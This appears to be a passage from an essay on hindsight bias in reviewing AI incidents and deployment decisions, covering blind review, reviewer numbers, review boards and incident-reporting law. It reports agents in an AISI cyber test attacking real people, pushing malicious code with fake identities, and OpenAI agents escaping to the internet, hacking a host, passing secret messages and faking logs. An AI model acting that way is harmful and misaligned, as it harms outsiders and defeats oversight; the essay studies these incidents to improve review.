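The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a decision that looked fine until July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed data leaving one of its systems during a test of how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. Some of the agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer. A human maintainer caught and rejected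 the code.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting harm. It also writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which makes the incident a near miss.

AISI had run the task 122 times with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models stayed within the limits in all 44 of their runs. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. Nobody monitored the runs live, and the conduct went on from 25 to 28 July.

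AISI writes that it had judged this arrangement an acceptable risk for earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. Evaluators commonly tested models this way. As far as anyone knew, the earlier tests had done no harm, so nothing had prompted a review.

Several of the faults AISI lists existed whether or not an agent misbehaved. Agents had internet access by default, and nobody had to justify it for each test. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended limits. AISI also writes that it already used finer control over network access in all its other evaluations. If that was also true in July, the institute was regularly using a safer method elsewhere, and under Davis's scorecard for intelligence failures, the blame would fall on the people who did not use it.

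The complaint that AISI should have foreseen the agents' conduct is harder to assess. AISI says the conduct was more severe than it had anticipated, and that it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed to be told to leave real people alone. But it could have found out by trying. If each run with Mythos 5 had the same 21% chance of going wrong, ten closely watched runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem. The true figure may be lower because the runs weren't fully independent: one agent left instructions that later ones found and used. A small trial would probably still have shown something, and an evaluator can judge whether to run one without knowing what it would find.

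AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar conduct that may have gone unnoticed. This is useful because it extends the review to decisions that seemed to end well, as NASA did when it rechecked its old launch pictures. Even if AISI finds nothing, the earlier decisions to leave internet access open had the same fault, because nobody was reconsidering the risk as models improved.

### Two reviews of one test

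In October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published a further review of the July test on the same day. AISI (2026) looked at how alignment failures, in which the model did not act as intended or keep to its limits, had contributed to the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined what the model's conduct revealed about its alignment.

| Review | What the reviewers could see | What they had at stake | What they mainly judged |
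|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, August | Their own systems and all 122 runs | The institute's reputation as a careful tester | The design of the test, and what the agents did |
| AISI, October | The July incident, and new runs in a simulated copy of the test | The same | Why the model behaved as it did |
| Anthropic, October | Transcripts of the nine runs in which its model went beyond the limits | The reputation of a model it had built | What the conduct revealed about the model |

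The two organisations have opposite interests in how people explain the incident, since blaming the test's design is worse for AISI and blaming the model's behaviour is worse for Anthropic. In its first public statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic emphasised testing, saying there was a need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely. Near the beginning of its October review, the company explains that AISI had enabled internet access and that the usual safeguards were off.

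But neither organisation simply followed its interest. AISI was the first to publish criticism of its own test, and Anthropic wrote that its model had taken "unsanctioned actions" that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. Because they had opposite interests, their agreement is more convincing than either finding would be alone.

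According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. One possible reason is better training, which would reflect well on Anthropic. The other is that newer models more often detect that they are being tested, which would mean the tests have become less informative. When weighing the two views, it matters that Anthropic knows about the training and AISI does not, and that Anthropic has a reason to prefer the training explanation.

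AISI could rerun the event it was reviewing, which almost no other review board can do. In AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model back into simulated copies of the test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 showed them most strongly.

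Repeating an event helps reduce hindsight bias because reviewers can count how often the conduct occurs instead of guessing how likely it was. Reviewers of a surgeon's decision can't do this because they can't repeat the operation on the same patient. However, the count only shows how risky the decision was, and a fair judgement depends on how risky it should have seemed at the time. The count shows both only if the people deciding could have run the same trial beforehand, as AISI could.

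Järviniemi and colleagues also advise evaluators to treat bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning shows that it believed nothing was real. This bears on near misses because an evaluator who sees an agent attack a simulated person might otherwise dismiss the attack on the grounds that the agent knew it was a test. The evaluator would then record the run as harmless, and the next decision would rely on that record.

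Both October reviews are mostly about the model and treat the people behind the test as background, though AISI gave an account of its own choices in August. Alignment researchers are the right people to study the model, but a reader who wants to know whether it was reasonable for AISI to leave internet access open, or for Anthropic to allow tests without safeguards on these terms, has mainly AISI's judgement of itself to rely on. In August, AISI also said it intended to have the evaluation organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) carry out an independent review, and that the two were still working out its scope.

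Anthropic's agreement for METR to investigate some other incidents gives an idea of what such a review could involve. In these incidents, Anthropic's models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. It also gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. These are valuable because they let a reviewer see how often the same conditions did not lead to an incident, which the file on an incident can't show.

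### METR's review of an earlier safety assessment

METR has also reviewed safety assessments that Anthropic had already made, which is the closest thing so far to an outside body judging an AI company's past decisions. Anthropic regularly publishes a report on the risks from its models, and one section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) is about AI speeding up AI research. The company's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is plausibly the cause.

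According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of the August report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found this estimate too low. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

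METR did this review as part of a larger project, which may have affected it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that by the autumn Anthropic's research was moving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Reviewers who have just concluded that research has doubled in speed may find it easier to see signs of a doubling in August, as Fischhoff's readers did with the British victory.

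METR's criticism of the public wording doesn't depend on the October figures, though. Brinsa compares the public report with the private version that METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that it "seems plausible" that the company exceeded it. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both versions date from August, so a slowdown in September would not have changed the difference between them.

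Anthropic's public statement accurately summarised the central estimate, and the company thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But an estimate this close to a threshold can't show whether the true figure is above or below it. If the uncertainty around 1.97 followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above two. Even if that chance were lowered because the estimate was probably too high, readers would want to know about it. The Butler committee similarly criticised Britain's dossier on Iraq's weapons for leaving out warnings.

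Later events have made the August statement look worse. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. The amended filing describes what Anthropic expected in November, but a reviewer who reads it now could easily conclude that the company must have known in August. It may have known, but only documents from August can show what it expected then.

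Forecasts written before the METR report are a useful check on how obvious the acceleration was. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists some of them. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. About six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more for one of its models. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz thought the result had been obvious for some time and was surprised that others were surprised. He may well have expected it, which his earlier posts could confirm, but the written forecasts suggest that many well-informed people outside Anthropic did not.

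Their surprise doesn't excuse Anthropic, which had information they lacked. A fair review should compare the August statement with the company's private report, as METR's criticism of the wording does. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project and hadn't seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. That conclusion is about November and doesn't settle whether the August report was misleading.

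METR has also criticised an assessment even though nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The reviewers could judge the argument without knowing whether its conclusion would turn out to be true. In November METR agreed that the risk was low but still questioned Anthropic's reading of the threshold. Few other reviews of AI decisions separate the conclusion from the reasoning this clearly.

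Risk reports help later reviewers by recording a company's doubts before anyone knows the outcome. Anthropic's August report listed limitations, including that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believed and might more often recognise when they were being tested. If one of these turns out to be true, a reviewer can see that Anthropic had considered it and ask what the company did about it. OpenAI published no such list for the GPT-4o update, so reviewers had to rely on the company's account of its staff's thinking.

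The reviewers' access and independence varied even between METR's own reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, looked at another part of the August report. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of it, and the company could have vetoed publication or cut any part of their text. Anthropic made no cuts, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. The November team saw far more, including extensive private data. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from that team's published review, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it.

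Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both sides were very uncertain about how to combine it. Outside readers can therefore see that a well-informed reviewer reached a verdict, but can't check whether knowing the October figures influenced how the reviewer read the August evidence.

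## Methods that keep the outcome out of the judgement

METR's reviewers could have first rated Anthropic's August report in writing, using only documents from August, and then looked at the October figures. Readers could then have seen how much the later figures changed the verdict.

In outcome-blind review, a board's staff put together the file as it stood on the day of the decision. Members rate the decision separately and in writing before the staff tell them what followed. They may change their ratings afterwards if they write down why, since the outcome may reveal something missing from the file. The board could also compare the first and second ratings to learn how much knowing the outcome changes its members' judgements, which reviewers can't normally see. The comparison would probably understate the effect, since people like to stay consistent with what they have already written.

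### Tests of blind review

Forensic scientists have a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking. According to *Biased and Biasing*, examiners should always look at the evidence before the suspect's material, so that they don't reason backwards from the suspect. The FBI moved towards this order partly because it had wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* adds that experts should begin with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For an AI board, that would probably mean reading test results and logs first, then memos, then any interviews recorded after the incident.

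Hugh and Dekker are more pessimistic in their medical review, *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*, where they call the available remedies relatively ineffective. One proposal is to mix a disputed pathology slide with many normal and abnormal ones, so that reviewers read it without knowing it is disputed. They describe this as "utopian". A year later, Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010) reported in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care* that they had done something very similar with scans.

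Researchers sent 31 radiologists six CT studies (detailed X-ray scans) chosen to resemble an ordinary emergency caseload. One came from a settled lawsuit. According to Yee's *AJR study finds holes in malpractice expert witness testimony*, the researchers described the exercise as a study of individual radiologists' performance, so the radiologists weren't looking for a legal case.

In the lawsuit, four radiologists testifying for the patient identified three findings that the original reader had left out. The case rested on one of them, a 1-millimetre widening of joints in the spine, which none of the 31 blind readers reported. The other two findings were fractures, and none of the blind readers reported the first, while 19 reported the second. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because 30 of the 31 found everything in another scan that showed similar injuries, according to Health Imaging's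 *AJR*.

If none of 31 readers reports a finding, the share of similar radiologists who would report it is probably below about 9%. At that rate, four radiologists picked at random would all report it less than once in 10,000 tries, so the expert witnesses were not reading the scan as ordinary radiologists do. But unlike the blind readers, they knew the outcome, the patient's side was paying them, and lawyers had presumably chosen them because they supported the claim. A single case can't show how much each of these differences mattered. The Dutch study by Plaum and colleagues better isolates the effect of knowing the outcome, because some of its doctors rated the same care without reading how the case ended.

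Some courts can hide the outcome by splitting a trial in two. The jury first decides whether the defendant's conduct fell short, and hears about the harm only if it did. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014), a master's thesis, reports that split trials tend to favour defendants somewhat more than ordinary ones, and that experiments have found the same. However, courts rarely split trials, and they don't choose which ones to split at random. Lawyers who want the jury to know about the harm may also hint at it.

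For a board, the main drawback of a blind stage is the time it takes people. Semelka and colleagues paid each of their 31 readers $100, and only 10 thought this would be enough for a court-ordered reading. A file on an AI release would take far longer to read than six scans.

The person who prepares the file has to know the outcome, and Gordon warns that this person will tend to select evidence that fits it, which would bias even board members who don't know the outcome. Arnold, a doctor who writes expert reports for both sides, suggests a partial solution in a letter, *Hindsight bias in medicolegal expert reports* (2002). Arnold asks for all of the defendant's notes on the patient and reads them from the beginning, before reading the allegations or anything about what happened later. A board could likewise ask for every document from a fixed period before the decision, though this would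 mean more reading.

### When the members already know the news

Members of an AI board will often know the outcome before they open the file. Anyone who followed AI in May 2025 knew that OpenAI had withdrawn its GPT-4o update, and Gordon thinks it is impossible to hide the outcome of such a well-known event. Even when the event is obscure, the request for a review is a clue that something went wrong. Hugh and Tracy (2002), in the article that Arnold was answering, quote a radiologist whose only question on receiving films from a lawyer is "what was missed on these films?" Gordon cites some evidence, though, that knowing only that something went wrong may distort judgement less than knowing the details.

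Gordon proposes an equivalent of a police line-up for expert witnesses. The expert would get several files on similar decisions, and would have to say which of them, if any, were negligent. Nobody seems to have tested the idea on expert witnesses, but a small calculation shows why it should help. In the earlier example of careful and careless deployment teams, a reviewer should put the chance that a team was careless at 83% after a harmful release and 49% after a harmless one. Suppose the reviewer gets six files and knows only that one of the six releases caused harm. The chance for each file is then the average:

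P(careless, given one harmful release among six) = (0.83 + 5 × 0.49) / 6 = 0.55

The reviewer would therefore open each file only slightly more suspicious than even odds would warrant. The other five files also show how common the faults are. If reviewers find the same faults in releases that ended well, the faults may still be real, but they are weak evidence that this team was unusually careless.

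A crime laboratory in Houston has shown that mixing in other cases is practical. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes how the laboratory's quality division, which is separate from the examiners, makes mock cases that look like police submissions and adds them to the firearms section's work. They make up about 5% of the caseload, or one case a month. In 51 such cases, the examiners made no wrong matches or exclusions, but they called 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer inconclusive. The laboratory can do this because it has a steady flow of real cases to hide the mock ones in. A board would have such a flow if it regularly reviewed a sample of releases, but not if it met only after a scandal.

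Staff could also disguise a famous case. Gordon describes an exercise for Israeli intelligence cadets that he heard about from colleagues who served in the intelligence corps. The cadets receive intelligence items very similar to those available before the 1973 war, altered just enough to hide their origin, and estimate the likelihood of an attack. Year after year they fail to predict it, although the 1973 failure is a standard part of their training. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, but if it is right, the 1973 attack was much harder to foresee than most Israelis believe.

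An AI case may be harder to disguise. Most AI researchers would probably think of GPT-4o if they read a file about a chatbot that testers found slightly off, even if the staff changed the company's name. In that case, a board could send the file to a panel of people who don't know the story and read their ratings before reaching its own verdict.

Another method, which Gordon takes from the legal scholars Christine Jolls and Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, is to hide the decision. Reviewers see the options and the risks of each, but not which option the decision maker chose. They may guess that something went wrong without knowing which option led to it. Gordon doubts that many real decisions come down to a few clear options, and points out that this method can't catch someone who failed to consider a better option. Deployment decisions may suit it better than most, since a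 company usually has to release a model, restrict it or hold it back. Reviewers also say what they would have done, and the Iowa doctors answered that kind of question in much the same way whatever happened to the patient.

Whichever method a board uses, it should check whether members worked out the outcome. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* describes how researchers running drug trials ask patients to guess which treatment they received. Asking members to guess the outcome may make them think harder about it, so a board should ask only after the ratings are in. It could then compare the ratings of those who guessed correctly with those of the rest.

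Nobody seems to have tried any of these methods on an AI company's decisions, so the idea that they would work there is an inference from medicine, law and forensic science.

### Considering the opposite

Reviewers who know the outcome can still consider the case for the opposite one. Heuer, the CIA officer, suggested that people investigating a failure should ask whether the opposite outcome would also have been predictable from the information available. For example, an investigator may find many warnings of a war that broke out. If they could have found as many signs of peace had peace held, the information was not enough to tell which would happen.

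Gordon reports that, among methods that change how people think about the task, listing reasons why things could have turned out differently has most consistently reduced hindsight bias, though it doesn't eliminate it. It has worked on experts too. In 1988, Arkes and colleagues asked neuropsychologists to write down one reason why each possible diagnosis might be correct, and the bias was less common among them than among those who wrote no reasons.

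Writing the list down seems to matter. Gordon cites Kamin and Rachlinski, who found that simply asking people to consider other outcomes did not help. The list should also be short, because Sanna and colleagues found that thinking of a few alternatives reduced the bias, while thinking of many increased it. This was probably because people again took the difficulty of finding reasons as evidence. A member reviewing the GPT-4o launch might write down two reasons why the testers' unease could have meant nothing, such as that testers may often dislike a change of tone that users go on to enjoy.

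Professional judges may be an exception. Anderson and colleagues found in 1997 that this method did not work on judges evaluating an auditor. The researchers speculated that experience of reasoning backwards from results had made the judges unwilling to consider hypothetical alternatives.

The same researchers had more success with another question. The auditor had misjudged a company's prospects, and the firm that bought the company was suing. They asked judges to list everyone who would have suffered if the auditor had made the opposite assessment and been wrong. This eliminated the outcome bias in the judges' ratings. However, this is only one study, and it did not ask the judges to estimate probabilities, so we can't tell whether they also came to see the bad result as less foreseeable.

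An AI board could ask who would have lost out if the company had held the model back unnecessarily. Asking this wouldn't excuse every release. Users would have lost little from a delay to the GPT-4o update, for instance. More people would have lost out if the company had delayed a fix for a security flaw.

### Warnings, incentives and leniency

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is easy but usually achieves little. Gordon lists other attempts that failed to reduce hindsight bias: explaining the bias in detail, urging people to try harder, paying them for accuracy, telling them they would have to answer for their judgements, and giving them feedback before another round.

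Hugh and Dekker also conclude that urging people to avoid hindsight bias doesn't work, but they still recommend teaching judges and expert witnesses about it. They hope courts will then make allowances for the bias. This is more plausible than expecting people to overcome it themselves, because a judge who still has the bias can discount an expert's claim that something "should have been obvious".

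Two results are more encouraging. The students in the forensic experiment largely followed a warning to disregard the later offence. Gordon describes a 2002 study in which Clarkson, Emby and Watt simulated the trial of an auditor and reduced the effect of the outcome with jury instructions that stressed how unfair it was to consider it. People may find it easier to stop holding a bad result against someone than to work out what odds they would have given without knowing the result. But the forensic students were estimating a risk, so this can't be the whole explanation.

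Clarkson and colleagues also tried telling jurors what a finding of negligence would do to the auditor's career and finances, which virtually eliminated the effect. But this works by adding sympathy, which helps careless defendants as well as careful ones. Israel's Winograd Commission, which examined the 2006 war in Lebanon, reported that it had tried to counter hindsight bias by passing judgement only when the fault was clear and evident. This rule makes a board more lenient, which protects unlucky people and some who decided badly, but it doesn't by itself shrink the outcome gap.

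### Criteria and probabilities written in advance

The outcome of a decision can't influence a rule written before it. Hugh and Tracy recommend that groups of doctors agree on explicit criteria for appropriate care, so that experts can judge the care without considering the outcome. They admit that such criteria are expensive to develop and can't cover every situation.

A reviewer who knows the outcome can also misapply a sound rule. Hugh and Dekker describe a diabetic man who developed an aggressive infection after an operation on an ingrown toenail and lost his leg below the knee. An expert cited national guidelines on diabetic foot infections and called the surgeon negligent for not prescribing an extra antibiotic from the start. Hugh and Dekker, one of whom gave an opinion in the case, reply that the guideline fits the later stages of such infections, which usually begin with bacteria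 that the surgeon's prescription covered. Although the guideline existed before the operation, the expert chose it after the infection. A board should therefore settle which criteria apply to a decision before its members learn the outcome.

For *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review* (2013), Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues trained 40 doctors to review hospital care. The doctors wrote short judgements on each phase of care and scored the care from 1 to 6 against written definitions. They reviewed the care of 1,566 patients with lung disease or heart failure. By the published counts, the average score was 4.46 for patients who died and 4.41 for those who survived, so there was no sign that the doctors judged care more harshly when the patient died.

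This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison is between different patients, those who died and those who survived. If the sickest patients received better care, for instance, that could hide a bias. Nobody scored the same notes without the structure, either. The definitions also allow the outcome to affect the score, because the lowest score is for care that did harm or could have done, while scores of 2 and 3 are for lapses with no potential for harm. A board's criteria should cover things that a reviewer could have checked on the day of the decision, such as whether the company had tested for each risk it had listed.

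Probabilities written down at the time are also useful. Gordon cites two studies in which people who could reread their own notes showed less hindsight bias when recalling their predictions. It is less clear whether one person's notes help someone else judge the decision, but they at least remove some guesswork. If a release memo gives a 5% chance of a serious problem, reviewers know what the team believed and only have to judge whether 5% was reasonable.

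A series of results can show whether a company's risk estimates are accurate much better than one bad result can. Suppose a company estimated a 5% chance of a serious problem for each of 40 releases. If the estimates were right, it should expect about two serious problems, and the chance of six or more would be only about 1.4%. A board that found six could conclude that the company underestimates its risks, without deciding whether any particular release was a mistake. Staff who know that reviewers will read their estimates may choose ones that protect themselves, but a long record would expose estimates that were consistently too high or too low.

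### How many reviewers

Professionals who review the same file often disagree. When two or three doctors separately reviewed the same notes with Hutchinson's method, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthesiologists who reviewed 48 mishaps agreed more than chance would predict. Neither their years in practice nor their experience of reviewing mishaps seemed to affect how much they agreed. Te similarly found that reviewers' demographics and attitudes left a significant share of the variation between them unexplained.

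Intelligence reports have the same problem. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) examined whether people can reliably apply the American tradecraft standards described earlier. According to an editorial, *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, single raters had poor reliability, and it took at least three to assess a report reliably.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much extra reviewers help. Treat each rating as the decision's merit plus the reviewer's personal error. Agreement between single reviewers, r, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from merit. Averaging the ratings of k reviewers leaves the merit alone and divides the variance of the errors by k, so the reliability of the average is:

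reliability of k reviewers = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.3, three reviewers reach 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.56 and five reach 1.5 / 2.2 = 0.68.

| Agreement between single reviewers | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Raising agreement between reviewers can therefore greatly reduce the number a board needs. To reach a reliability of 0.8, it needs ten reviewers if single reviewers agree at 0.3, but only four if they agree at 0.52. To measure how well its own reviewers agree, a board has to have some files reviewed twice. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, a plan for reviewing 4,000 hospital records, sets aside 800 for double review.

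The formula assumes that reviewers make their errors independently, which they can't do if they know each other's views. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that a second firearms examiner who knows the first one's conclusion tends to reinforce errors instead of catching them. In the field study *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, examiners disagreed on 42.3% of conclusions when the second examiner did not know the first one's view, and on about 12.5% when the second examiner did. The odds that a proposed conclusion became final were also about 2.5 times higher for high-status examiners. A board should therefore collect its ratings before anyone speaks. Discussion afterwards may be useful for other reasons, but according to Gordon it does not reduce hindsight bias.

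More reviewers also can't remove a bias that they share. Suppose a bad outcome lowers every member's rating by half a point:

rating = merit − 0.5 + personal error

Averaging five ratings shrinks the personal errors, but the average is still half a point too low because every rating contains the same −0.5 error. A larger board can even make a wrong verdict more likely. Suppose a decision deserves 0.3 on a scale where anything below zero means a bad decision, and personal errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point.

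| Members | Chance of wrongly calling the decision bad, no shared bias | Same chance, shared bias of half a point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 58% |
| 5 | 25% | 67% |
| 20 | 9% | 81% |

Shared outcome bias can also make a board look more reliable than it is. If some cases ended well and others badly, and every member reacts to the outcomes in the same way, their ratings will agree more closely than their views of the decisions do. A board that measures its agreement should use the ratings members gave before they learned the outcomes.

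## Who should sit on AI incident review boards

A larger board can't average away a bias that all its members share, so the choice of members matters as well as the number. There doesn't appear to be a standing AI incident review board yet, but two American boards in other fields filled their seats in very different ways.

### Two American boards

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one political party, and at least three must have technical knowledge of a subject such as accident reconstruction, safety engineering or human factors. Career investigators collect the evidence and draft a report, and the members vote on the report and the probable cause.

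No agency could employ an expert on every aircraft, so the NTSB lets the airline, the manufacturer, the pilots' union and others join an investigation as "parties". They send technical staff, who work under an NTSB investigator to establish facts, such as how a valve behaves when it freezes. The NTSB doesn't accept lawyers or insurers in this role. Parties may propose conclusions, but they don't write the analysis or vote on the cause.

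The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine a company or ground an aircraft. It issues recommendations, which regulators and companies may reject. Congress also barred people suing for damages from using the board's reports as evidence, although they may use the investigators' factual findings. That gives witnesses less reason to hold back.

A manufacturer that helps the board establish the facts may be sued over the same accident, a conflict of interest that a 2000 RAND Corporation study criticised. The board's independence also depends on presidents not removing its members, and President Trump removed one, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

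The NTSB mainly investigates what caused an accident and how to prevent another, which requires knowing how the flight ended. Finding the cause doesn't settle whether the captain made a reasonable decision with the information available. An AI board that judges deployment decisions would have to determine both what caused an incident and whether the decision was reasonable when it was made.

In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board within the Department of Homeland Security to review major hacks. Its members were officials from agencies such as the National Security Agency and the FBI, and security experts from companies, including Google. They all had other jobs, and the board couldn't force anyone to give evidence.

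At a Senate hearing in January 2024, witnesses criticised the lack of full-time investigators and the industry members' conflicts of interest. A security executive at a technology company may have to review a competitor, a customer or a supplier. Members with such a tie can step aside, but in a concentrated industry that may remove the people who know the technology best.

Officials can have conflicts of interest too. Biden's order told the board to begin by reviewing the 2020 SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence broke into the systems of several federal departments. Two of them, Homeland Security and Justice, had officials on the board. The board instead reviewed a flaw in widely used software and never published a review of SolarWinds.

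In 2024 the board published a harsh report on Microsoft, whose email service Chinese hackers had broken into the year before. It concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred". The board supported this judgment, which would otherwise sound like hindsight, by showing that other cloud providers used safeguards that Microsoft lacked. A reviewer could have checked this before the attack.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were then reviewing Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The board's future has been in doubt since. An AI board that exists only as long as one department wants it could end the same way.

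### What AI companies must report

A board can review only the incidents it hears about. In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The law set up a system for reporting critical safety incidents (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Large developers that break its rules may have to pay up to $1 million per violation, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also cover incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

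SB 53 requires reporting mainly when someone has died or been injured, when a catastrophic risk has led to harm, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that points to a much higher catastrophic risk. An incident at OpenAI tested this definition in the summer of 2026. During an internal test, AI agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mission Local, citing an independent report by METR, writes that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

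Californian officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with the rest of the industry.

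OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed, would have covered the incident.

A threshold based on harm has the same defect as the English hospital rule, because it selects cases by their outcome. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the more serious incidents and near misses, rules on the data that developers must preserve, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

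*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a brief from the Georgetown research centre CSET, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argued that governments should treat advanced AI as a "security-critical" sector, like civilian nuclear power and aviation, and legally require companies to report incidents after release. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) included near misses in its working definition of an incident, but noted that the field had not agreed on one.

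American federal agencies have begun developing a common vocabulary for AI incidents. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the agencies call it a "control incident" when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is harmed. A control near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

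Hoefer describes something close to a control incident, in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. The department processed none of them. Under a rule that requires reports only after an injury, nobody would have had to report this, even though the model had repeatedly crossed from a test into a live system.

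The federal practices call for a root-cause analysis and a report after each incident. British law imposes no such duty. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting and of independent checks on safety claims among ten gaps in the country's approach. The committee praises AISI but stresses that AISI isn't a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation for access to models and incidents.

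The newest arrangement is also voluntary. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed an accord they had signed with the Trump administration and agreed to hire by the end of the month an external auditor to monitor model safety. Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

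An auditor employed by the company under review has some of the same incentives as an expert witness paid by one side. But an auditor who is present before anything goes wrong could record what the company believed about each release at the time, including releases that later caused no trouble. Those records would be more useful to a review board than almost any interview after an incident.

### Whether AI safety has experts in the sense that matters

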